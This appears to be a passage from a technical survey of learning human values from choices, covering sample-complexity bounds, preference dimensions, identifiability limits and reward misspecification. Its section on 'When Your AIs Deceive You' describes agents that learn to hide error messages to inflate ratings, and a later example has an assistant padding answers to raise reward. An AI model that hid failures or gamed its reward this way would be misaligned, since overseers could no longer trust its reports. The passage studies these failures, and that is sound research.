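A more modest defence is that a weight vector only has to be a useful summary for one task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They think that in narrow settings, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or getting help with maths homework, people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, and a single reward can represent those trade-offs. A short task also leaves little time for values to change and gives the system fewer chances to influence them. Framing can still affect people's answers, and people can misjudge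 what they want.

This defence does not cover a general assistant that uses the same weights in every context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect reward models learned in one context to generalise poorly to others, and a single conversation can move from train times to whether to leave a job. Even a narrow task can change without warning. An exchange rate between pay and time describes the parent well as long as every shift on offer ends by 6 p.m. But if a shift ending at 7 p.m. appears, an assistant that uses only that rate will recommend it whenever the pay is high enough.

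## How many weights a person's values need

A system can use a weight vector that describes someone well only if the person supplies enough evidence to estimate it. Estimating two weights may take only a few of the person's choices, but estimating a thousand might take more than anyone is willing to make. Researchers disagree about how many weights people's values need, partly because they have counted different things.

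### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI systems can learn human values only if a small set of numbers drives those values. Evolution works through small genetic changes, which can make limited adjustments to behaviour only if motivation passes through a few narrow channels in the brain. Compressing many concerns into these channels loses information, which would make people inconsistent but leave fewer numbers to infer. The post therefore suggests that inconsistency, which many people think makes values harder to learn, may be a good sign.

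A reader's comment on *the big picture of alignment talk part 1* summarises a similar argument that, because the genome is small, the innate sources of human values can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of rough face detectors.

One commenter on the bottleneck post objected that simple rewards in the brain stem can produce complicated values, because what a mind learns also depends on a lifetime of experience. They added that effective learning algorithms favour simple solutions, so values could be fairly simple without any genetic bottleneck. The argument from evolution therefore makes a small number of weights plausible but does not prove it.

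### How many demonstrations are enough

The post's claim that complex values would be unlearnable relies on a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program, which matches an expert's feature totals, will perform almost as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, and therefore of weights. A discount γ of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable shortfall in total discounted reward, δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding that shortfall, and the logarithm is natural. Each demonstration is a complete, independent run of the task. The theorem also assumes that features lie between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

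With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, ten weights give about 120 million demonstrations (20 million × 6.0), and a thousand weights give about 21 billion (2 billion × 10.6). The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes that many demonstrations.

However, the theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which may be more than necessary. Abbeel and Ng tested their program on simulated grids with 64 features. At the settings above, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations, but the program approached the expert's performance after a few. In their driving simulator, which had 15 features, a single two-minute drive was enough for each driving style.

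The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but ε is an absolute amount of reward. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can reach 100, so a tolerance of 0.1 is a thousandth of the maximum. A tolerance of 10% of the maximum requires ε = 10, which reduces the results to about 12,000 and 2.1 million demonstrations.

Even the hundredfold penalty for having more weights comes mostly from the method of proof. Abbeel and Ng limit the combined error across all the features, so each feature needs a more accurate estimate as k grows. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, limit the largest error in any single feature. This is sufficient because the weights sum to 1, so the error in total reward cannot exceed the largest feature error. Their formula is

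m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

where ε′ is at most ε/3. The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. At the post's settings, ten weights require 108 million demonstrations and a thousand require 191 million, less than twice as many. Syed and Schapire believe that this improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

These figures are still far too high in practice. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) compared Syed and Schapire's bound with a Bayesian method on 200 small grids with eight features. After one demonstration, the Bayesian method estimated that the learned behaviour would lose at most 0.94 points of reward, excluding the worst 5% of the posterior. Such estimates held in 98% of tests. Syed and Schapire's bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the same limit. With one demonstration,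 it gave a limit of 143 points, although no behaviour on these grids could lose more than 20. The Bayesian estimate is a weaker guarantee because it depends on the prior and the choice model.

The theorem also concerns performance rather than values. Abbeel and Ng note that their program may never recover the expert's weights, so we cannot use the theorem to estimate how much evidence it would take to learn them.

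### The fewest answers that could be enough

A counting argument like the earlier one for 625 weight vectors gives the minimum number of answers needed. If each weight can take 20 equally likely values, identifying the right one takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. Each yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit, so ten weights require about 43 answers and a thousand require about 4,300, however well the system chooses its questions.

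| Calculation | 10 weights | 1,000 weights | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 120 million demonstrations | 21 billion demonstrations | Enough to perform almost as well as the expert |
| Syed and Schapire | 108 million demonstrations | 191 million demonstrations | Enough to perform almost as well as the expert |
| Counting | 43 answers | 4,300 answers | The minimum for identifying the weights |

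The rows are not directly comparable, since a demonstration can provide much more than 1 bit. Real answers usually provide less than 1 bit. The best question in the running example gave 0.32 bits. At that rate, ten weights would take about 135 answers and a thousand weights about 13,500.

The minimum also depends on the information the system starts with. Suppose a person cares about only 10 of 1,000 features, and the system must identify which ones. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten, so finding the right one takes 78 bits, and setting the ten weights takes another 43. The total is about 120 answers instead of 4,300. Abbeel and Ng saw a similar effect on their grids, where only about a tenth of the features had any weight. Their program needed fewer demonstrations when they specified which features these were.

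Other results show how many comparisons or demonstrations particular methods need. *As you like it* (2018) represents a person by an ideal point in n dimensions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its method can locate this point to within a distance ε with a number of comparisons proportional to n/ε, and substantially fewer if it chooses each comparison based on earlier answers. Bajgar and colleagues proved that the expected number of demonstrations needed is at most the initial uncertainty divided by the least information each one provides. They measure uncertainty about how much reward a plan would lose, so a weight that never affects the plan does not increase this bound.

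A thousand equally uncertain weights would therefore be far too many to learn from one chatbot user's choices. Complex values may still be learnable, because a prior based on other people's choices could remove much of the uncertainty, and a single remark from the user can provide several bits of information.

### Twenty-one categories of preference

Some evidence suggests that a short list of features covers most preferences. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that 21 categories, selected from nearly 5,000 preferences, capture over 89% of the variation between individuals. If each person had one weight per category, the counting argument would give a minimum of about 91 answers.

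The researchers took 18,319 comparisons between chatbot answers, told GPT-4o which answer had won, and asked it for the likely stylistic reasons. It produced 4,469 distinct reasons, such as conciseness, and then grouped them into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons.

The 89% figure is the share of GPT-4o's reasons that these categories cover. The researchers did not compare one person's choices with another's, so the figure does not measure how much people differ. Clarity, the largest category, appeared in 48% of comparisons. If nearly everyone likes clear answers, clarity could explain many choices but almost none of the differences between people.

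Fifty people then checked the reasons by guessing why somebody else had preferred an answer. They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. This is evidence that the categories cover most reasons for this kind of choice, although the participants were explaining other people's choices and picking from a list of suggested reasons.

The categories also leave out a lot of detail. Clarity alone combines 474 of the original reasons, and conciseness means something different for computer code than for writing about art. Humour matters more in questions about the arts than in computing questions, where it hardly matters. Vodrahalli and colleagues sorted the conversations into 21 topics, so a separate weight for each category in each topic would make 441 weights.

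### The first hundred of 2,048 directions

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for preference features inside language models. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted the model's internal numbers for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. They then used principal components, as PReF did, to order the directions of these differences by how much variation each explains. Each direction can serve as a reward feature, and their smaller model has 2,048 directions.

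Of the first 100 directions tested, the first had the best overall accuracy, and most of the other strong ones came before number 40. But later directions were sometimes better for particular qualities. Number 32 was the best for reasoning in the smaller model, and number 37 was the best for linguistic creativity in a larger one.

The researchers also combined all 100 directions, weighting them using five comparisons for each of five qualities, such as humour. With the smaller model, accuracy on new comparisons was 90%, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model. Using 100 random directions gave 85%, so much of the improvement came from having many directions to combine rather than from choosing those that explained the most variation.

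Using more than 100 directions brought little further improvement on these tests. Luo and colleagues did not examine the last directions and left open whether they contain noise or meaningful subtleties. Their data did not record who made each choice, so the order of the directions reflects how chosen and rejected answers differ, not how people differ.

### Differences between people and the values of one person

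A few numbers can describe how people differ even when each person cares about many things. Suppose Ana's weights on brevity, warmth and accuracy are (0.8, 0.2, 5) and Ben's are (0.2, 0.8, 5). One number, the balance between brevity and warmth, is enough to tell them apart, even though each has three weights and the largest, accuracy, is the same for both.

Several results suggest that people's values differ in fairly simple ways. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on LoRe's finding that a few dimensions can capture much of the disagreement between annotators. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a personalised reward model improved slightly when the number of base reward functions rose from one to two, and adding more made little difference.

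A small number of weights may also reflect a lack of data. Wojtowicz and colleagues limit their method to a few dimensions because each choice provides little information. Luo and colleagues found that with only three comparisons, using fewer directions could work better, because the system was less likely to give a direction the wrong weight. The best number of weights for a small dataset can therefore be much lower than the number of things a person cares about.

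The number of weights needed to explain one person's choices also depends on the options. An exchange rate between pay and time seems to be enough to explain the choices of the parent in the earlier example until someone offers her a shift that ends after 6 p.m. Even a varied set of options may involve features that nobody has named. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) compared answers with the typical position of each named preference inside a reward model. Some answers were far from every one of these positions, so the researchers could not tell what those answers' scores depended on.

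The bottleneck post proposes testing how many dimensions a person's values have by measuring how predictions improve with more comparisons. It predicts that the improvement will slow sharply after roughly 150 comparisons if values have about ten dimensions. This test would show how many comparisons the system can use on the questions it asks, but it could miss features that rarely vary in those questions.

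### How much one feature can contain

The number of weights also doesn't measure how complicated each feature is. One commenter on the bottleneck post cited *emergent misalignment*, in which training a language model to write insecure code also makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. One or a few directions inside the model can control this effect. The commenter took this as evidence that a very small part of the model's internal space underlies its understanding of morality.

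Another commenter replied that a direction can point to a concept without describing it. A model may have only one direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number, because the number is useful only to someone who already knows what an elephant is. In the same way, a model can represent how good something is with one number because the rest of the model contains its understanding of goodness.

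The first commenter accepted much of this and suggested a rough upper limit. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 64 billion bits. Those bits also hold everything else the model knows, so its description of goodness must be smaller than that. But this limit is far larger than the 43 bits needed to set ten weights.

The size of the description matters less for a system that learns from people's choices if the system already has the right concept. A language model that has the concept of warmth can learn how much Ana values it without learning what warmth is. But people may understand a feature differently, as participants did when Blair and colleagues asked them to define respect. A single weight on "respect" would hide most of these differences.

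### Why small dimensions can matter

A feature's share of the variation depends on how often it varies as well as how much people care about it. Suppose the two answers in every pair differ by 1 point on brevity, and in one pair in a thousand, one answer recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. A user gives brevity a weight of 1 and the dangerous recommendation a weight of −10. If the differences are independent and equally likely to favour either answer, brevity contributes 1² × 1 = 1 to the variance of the reward gap between the two answers, and the dangerous recommendation contributes 10² × 0.001 = 0.1.

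Brevity therefore explains 91% of the variance. If this user never made mistakes, a system that used only brevity to predict their choices would be wrong in about one pair of answers in 2,000. In each of those pairs, it would choose the dangerous answer because it was shorter. A system that searches for the highest-scoring answer could encounter such cases much more often.

According to a passage quoted in the bottleneck post, *Alignment is Localized* (2025) found that four components explaining about 15% of the variance reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training on a language model. The post cites this as evidence for a bottleneck, but it also shows that the components explaining most of the variance need not be the ones that produce most of the effect.

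Africa and Irving (2026), writing for the research organisation Resolution, discuss a related problem in the behaviour of AI models. They reject the idea of a single dimension from good to evil and hope to find a structure of about 1,000 dimensions. They warn that even then, correcting a model's behaviour along those dimensions could push bad behaviour into others.

Brown and Niekum's driving simulation shows how easily a method can overlook a rare but important feature. They gave their program one demonstration of a driver who changed lanes at random but avoided collisions. They used two methods to estimate how much reward three other drivers would lose. One compared how often each feature occurred and assumed the worst possible weights, while the other used the posterior over weights.

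| Driver | Collisions | Estimated loss from feature totals | Estimated loss from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Comparing feature totals ranked the safe driver worst because its lane use differed most from the demonstration and collisions took up little of the driving time. The posterior ranked the drivers correctly because it was also based on the demonstrator's decisions, which made sense only if collisions mattered a great deal.

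## What choices cannot reveal about values

Some weight vectors make identical predictions about every possible choice. Bayes' rule then multiplies their probabilities by the same number after each observation, so the ratio between them stays at its prior value. A person's weights are *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single out one vector. Weights are often not identifiable from choices. Sometimes only their units remain unknown, but in the worst case a set of values and its exact opposite both fit the same behaviour.

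### Scale, linked features and levels

A person's choices don't determine the scale of their reward weights, because multiplying all the weights by a constant has the same effect on choice probabilities as multiplying β, the consistency of the person's choices, by that constant. A person with weights of (2, 1) and β = 1 picks each answer with the same probability as someone with weights of (1, 0.5) and β = 2.

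An assistant that serves one person can ignore the scale of the weights, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change how they rank answers. The scale matters when the assistant has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, since someone who seems to care twice as much may only be choosing twice as consistently. Requiring each person's weights to sum to 1 fixes the scale, but it assumes that everyone cares the same amount in total.

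A more serious problem is that choices cannot separate the weights of features that always change together. Suppose an assistant scores answers on brevity and detail, and every shorter answer is less detailed by the same amount. If two answers differ by (0.6, −0.6), the reward gap is 0.6 × (w₁ − w₂), so choices reveal only the difference between the two weights. If that difference is 0.6, the person may like short answers and not care about detail, with weights of (0.6, 0), or may dislike detail and not care about length, with weights of (0, −0.6).

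The prior determines which of these possibilities becomes the estimate. If the weights are independent and normally distributed under the prior, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate settles at (0.3, −0.3). The standard deviation of each weight never falls below 0.71, however many choices the person makes. A pair in which one answer is both shorter and more detailed would make it possible to estimate the weights separately, if the assistant can write such an answer.

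Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 10 points to both answers doesn't change the gap, so an assistant can learn that Ana prefers the checklist without learning whether either answer is worth reading. A linear formula with no constant hides this because it gives a reward of zero to any answer that scores zero on every feature. If people only compare answers to the same request, the unknown constant can also differ between requests. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, derives a similar limit for agents whose behaviour is exactly a Bayesian update. Their behaviour determines the relative rewards within each context but not the baseline, which can differ between contexts.

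Asking people to judge answers against absolute standards can supply the missing level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes the worth of an answer by a bell curve. Comparisons cannot determine the level of these curves or their overall scale, but the paper proves that judgments against two fixed thresholds can. If an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1, the mean and standard deviation of its worth are both 1. This works only if people apply the thresholds consistently, and annotators are known to use rating scales in different ways.

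### Which ambiguities do harm

Whether an ambiguity in the reward matters depends on how a system will use the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which changes to the reward would leave an unlimited supply of each kind of data the same, and which would leave the result of each use the same. By their test, a kind of data is sufficient for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

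In the example of brevity and detail, a person's choices cannot reveal whether the same number has been added to both weights. As long as every short answer lacks detail, the addition does not change the ranking, so it is harmless. It can do harm once the assistant learns to write answers that are both short and detailed.

Tasks with several steps allow another undetectable change, called *potential shaping*. It assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), with zero for situations that end the task, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting point, so the ranking of plans stays the same. A robot watching someone walk to the kitchen therefore cannot tell whether the person enjoys each step closer and equally dislikes each step back, or cares only about arriving. *A Lecture Note on Offline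 RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents this as a limit of the model itself, which no estimation method can overcome using behaviour alone.

| Unlimited data | What stays open | Enough to find the best plan in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations that include every equally good action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Demonstrations with Boltzmann errors | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results | Yes |
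| Comparisons of complete runs, with Bradley–Terry errors | Potential shaping that treats all starting points alike, and rewards for steps nobody can reach | Yes |
| Comparisons of complete runs, without errors | At least the same changes, plus the scale | Not always, if outcomes are random |

Demonstrations that are informative in one environment can be uninformative in another. Suppose a shortcut leads to a park or a car park with equal probability, and demonstrations show that its average reward is 5. The park could be worth 10 and the car park nothing, or the reverse. In another town, the same shortcut might always lead to the park, and the demonstrations would not show whether to take it. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment, demonstrations from the old one may leave its reward completely unconstrained.

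Their proof allows the reward to be any function of a step and its result. A weight vector over a few features rules out most of these functions, so its predictions should carry over better to new environments. This requires that the features varied separately in the original environment. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to rewards with several objectives.

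### Judging stretches of behaviour

In robotics, people often compare short clips of behaviour instead of complete runs. The usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip (its *partial return*) and choose between the totals according to the Bradley–Terry formula. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes three situations in which even unlimited comparisons of this kind may not reveal the best behaviour.

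If people never make mistakes, their comparisons show the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. In one example, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of losing 10 points. A person prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether a win is worth 9 points or 11. But the gamble averages −0.5 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the best action is to play safe in the first and gamble in the second.

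Mistakes would reveal the difference. With β = 0.1, a person picks playing safe over losing 73% of the time. They pick winning over playing safe 71% of the time if a win is worth 9 points and 75% if it is worth 11. Skalse and colleagues caution that this works only if people err exactly as the formula assumes, since many other patterns of error would not reveal the distances.

A second failure occurs in tasks that can end early. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing them cannot reveal the constant. Yet a robot that loses 1 point per step should reach its goal quickly, while one that gains a point should avoid the goal and keep moving. In grid-based tasks, Knox and colleagues found that the usual model performed very badly until they added a workaround.

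Comparisons of single steps also don't reveal how patient a person is. They can show that a person values one result at 3 points and another at 2, but not whether the better result is worth waiting for. If the person discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, the better result is worth 2.7 points after a one-step wait. If the factor is 0.5, it is worth 1.5, and the person should take the other result now. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of human feedback, in training language models, treat each answer as a single step.

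Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. Suppose one clip ends with a car speeding towards a wall, just before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the crash has not happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues proved that comparisons based on regret identify a reward that gives the same best behaviour as the true one in all three situations. Their model also predicted crowdworkers' choices in a delivery game better than partial return did. However, it assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely in tasks where they lack expertise.

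### When people miss part of what happened

Choices depend on what people believe as well as what they want. A driver who takes the motorway may want to save fuel or may wrongly believe the city centre is congested. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how economists have tried to infer rewards, beliefs and patience together from behaviour, a problem that has no unique answer without further restrictions.

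*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who judge an AI agent from an incomplete record of its work. In the paper's example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. The person judging it reads only the log. If they do not suspect that a clean log might hide a failure, they rate a hidden failure above a visible one, and training on their choices teaches the agent to hide errors.

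Lang and colleagues describe two faults in agents trained on people's ratings. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent gets better ratings by making people overestimate its results more than they would if it behaved in the best way. In *overjustification*, the agent sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated, for example by producing a long log that the person doesn't want to read. They proved that the agent shows at least one of these faults if a given situation always produces the same record, the behaviour it learns looks best to people but isn't, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best to them.

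Choices can leave a person's values undetermined even when the model of the person's beliefs is correct. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so choices reveal only the average value of these two cases. Suppose the person considers them equally likely and the average is 5. Both could be worth 5, or success with suppressed errors could be worth 10 and success without suppression worth 0. A system that learned the second reward would keep hiding errors. In the example with the long log, by contrast, the choices and beliefs together determine the value of every complete run, up to a constant. In three of four simulated tests, accounting for beliefs led to the best action, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

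People can also overlook information that is in front of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because an important difference is hidden. In both cases, people may pick each answer about half the time. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as

η + β × (reward gap)

where β measures attention to the difference and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the first answer. Both can vary from pair to pair. If the defaults are unrestricted, any set of rewards fits any comparison data, so neither more comparisons nor a more flexible reward model can recover the right one. Even with β known and no default tendency, the number of comparisons needed to find the better of two similar answers grows with 1/β² when attention is low. A tenth of the attention means about 100 times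 as many comparisons.

Uneven attention can reverse the order of two options in the learned ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People pick A over B and A over C 60% of the time, but they pick B over C 88% of the time because C's flaw is obvious next to B. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but with equal numbers of each comparison, B wins 64% of its contests and A only 60%, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. Xing found patterns in Arena votes that chance does not explain and no single set of scores can reproduce. Uneven attention may be the cause, but differences in taste between voters can produce similar patterns.

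### Separating what people want from how they err

Most methods assume that people at least tend to choose what they believe is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system can learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward was.

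Very different explanations can fit the same choices. For example, Ana's choices could come from her weights and a choice consistency of 5, or from an anti-rational Ana whose weights have the opposite signs and whose choice consistency is −5, so that she usually picks the answer she likes less.

| | Rational Ana | Anti-rational Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on brevity and warmth | (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.8, −0.2) |
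| Choice consistency, β | 5 | −5 |
| Reward from the checklist | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| Reward from the longer answer | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Chance of picking the checklist | 85% | 85% |
| Answer that serves her better | Checklist | Longer answer |

The two minus signs cancel for every possible pair of answers. If the prior gives the rational Ana a probability of 99% and the anti-rational Ana 1%, those probabilities will be the same after a million choices. A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, explains why this matters more for preferences than for science. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either one, but the two Anas need opposite answers even though they lead to the same predictions.

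Ordinary behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. The rewards for the two motives are exactly opposite, and her decision is rational under both.

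When two theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to that length, so this measure can't separate the two Anas.

Some of the shortest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd. One combines a planner that always produces the observed behaviour with a reward of zero for everything, so the person wants nothing. Another combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the person actually does, so they never make mistakes. A reasonable explanation has to include much more detail, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect reasonable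 explanations to be longer than the absurd ones. They argue for this but do not prove it, and their other results on simplicity assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code.

A more ordinary bias can also be impossible to detect. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly tries options with unknown success rates but misperceives some of the results. Suppose the user recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 50% of failures for successes. An option that works 20% of the time then seems to work 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 58% of the time, and one that works 70% of the time seems to work 78% of the time. This user would behave identically to an unbiased user who has the same prior, explores in the same way, and has options that actually work 58% and 78% of the time. An observer who sees the choices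 but not the results can never tell the two users apart.

### What can be done about it

One reply is that much of this ambiguity does not affect the best action. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the ambiguity could matter by calculating each decision's largest loss under any reward that fits the data. They then choose the decision for which this loss is smallest.

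Suppose the assistant knows that the weight on brevity is 0.6 higher than the weight on detail, and that both are between −1 and 1. The weight on detail is therefore between −1 and 0.4. A short, sketchy answer with scores of (0.8, 0.2) for brevity and detail always beats a long, detailed one with scores of (0.2, 0.8), so the ambiguity makes no difference to that choice. If the assistant then finds a way to write a short, detailed answer with scores of (0.8, 0.8), that answer could be up to 0.24 points better than the sketchy one or up to 0.6 points worse. The method sends the sketchy answer, so asking another question first could gain up to 0.24 points.

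Economists have similarly found that some predictions about behaviour in new conditions hold under every explanation that fits the data. But this approach doesn't help with the two Anas, because sending either the checklist or the longer answer could lose 0.34 points.

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to combine different kinds of feedback. Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each can detect a change in the reward that the other misses. They add that most sources miss similar changes within one environment, so observing people in several environments may help more. Response times can also add information about the strength of a preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses them to learn rewards from fewer comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that response times reflect differences in value,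 but notes that the relationship is complicated. A choice may be slow because the two answers are equally good or just because they are long.

A user can also state the missing information, for example by telling the assistant that they like detail but have little time to read. This separates the two weights immediately, but it does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because speaking is also behaviour. An anti-rational Ana could misdescribe her wishes just as she acts against them.

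Experiments on the user can reveal some biases. Biechy and colleagues analyse a test in which the system makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps choosing it. They prove that enough failures can distinguish the two kinds of user almost perfectly if their initial belief in the option is strong. However, the test requires giving people bad results on purpose, and it does not work on someone who overlooks some successes but always recognises failures.

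Resolving the remaining ambiguity requires assumptions about what people want and how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and see their result as a reason to find a small set of good ones. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A designer can state these assumptions openly so that others can dispute them.

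*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that learn from several experts, some of whom may deliberately give wrong answers. The method gives each expert a trust value, which is negative if the system should reverse that expert's choices. Reversing the signs of the reward weights and every trust value fits the data equally well, as with the two Anas. The researchers therefore assume that reliable experts outnumber hostile ones. In simulations where this was true, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time.

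Designers can also study how people err in tasks where their aims are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they did not want to hit obstacles. It also describes work that used tasks with known rewards to estimate how consistently people choose or what they believe their actions will lead to. A system can then use these estimates to infer rewards in other tasks, assuming that people err in similar ways there. This assumption is easier to check for two driving tasks than for driving and choosing a career.

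## What happens when a person's values lie outside the space

Bayes' rule divides a fixed total of probability among the weight vectors in the hypothesis space. If a person makes a choice that is unlikely under every vector, the vectors that gave it the highest likelihood still gain probability, because the posterior must sum to 1. If three vectors give a choice likelihoods of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, the posterior is the same as if the likelihoods were 0.0088, 0.0050 and 0.0012. Only P(choice), the average likelihood, shows how poorly the whole set predicted the choice, and dividing by it removes that information from the posterior.

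If the space lacks a feature the person cares about, the posterior can still be narrow, so the system may be wrong without appearing uncertain. When the space does contain the right vector, any remaining ambiguity tends to keep the posterior wide.

### A taste for length that the user lacks

A standard result in statistics describes where such a posterior ends up. Suppose that a person's choices are independent, that their frequencies stay the same, and that the prior does not rule out the best candidate. The posterior then concentrates on the weight vector w that minimises

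Σ p(choice) log [p(choice) / P(choice | w)]

where p(choice) is how often the person actually makes each choice. This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the predictions are from the person's behaviour. If one vector has the lowest value, the posterior becomes ever more confident in it, even if it describes the person badly.

For example, suppose a user always picks the more accurate of two answers, but the assistant's only feature is length. One answer in each pair is one unit longer than the other, and in 80% of pairs the longer answer is also the more accurate one. The user therefore picks the longer answer 80% of the time. With β fixed at 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives

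P(longer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

which equals 0.8 when w = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the prior is broad, the estimate tends towards this value, with a standard error of about 1/√(n × 0.8 × 0.2) after n choices.

| Choices | Typical weight on length | Standard error | Picks of the shorter answer in a row that would return the weight to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 1.39 | 0.025 | 6,000 |

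The user does not care about length, so the correct weight is zero. After 10,000 choices, the estimate is about 55 standard errors from zero. The model still passes an obvious check, because it correctly predicts that the user will pick the longer answer 80% of the time. It treats the other 20% of choices as mistakes.

The error shows when longer answers are not usually the more accurate ones. That is likely once the assistant starts writing answers to earn a high reward, because padding an answer is easier than making it more accurate. The user always picks a short, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one, but the assistant expects them to pick the long one 80% of the time. Adding a feature for accuracy would solve the problem. The shorter answer was more accurate in a fifth of the original pairs, and the user's picks in those pairs would show which feature mattered.

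### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved that optimising an incomplete reward can cause unlimited harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A system maximises a reward that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

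By the theorem, for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising a reward leaves the person at or below that level if an attribute the reward ignores can fall far enough. This holds for every such reward if and only if the feasible states above any given level of utility form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. The usual reason is diminishing returns, where each extra unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it takes.

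Suppose a person's utility is x + y, both attributes start at 0, and limited resources require eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. A system whose reward counts only x will keep cutting y to raise x, though x can never exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If y cannot fall below −1, the system ends with x at 0.49 and total utility at −0.51. If y can fall to −10, x rises to 0.69 and utility drops to −9.31. The compactness condition matters because some trade-offs do no harm. If the constraint were x + y ≤ 0, the system could exchange one attribute for the other indefinitely without changing the total.

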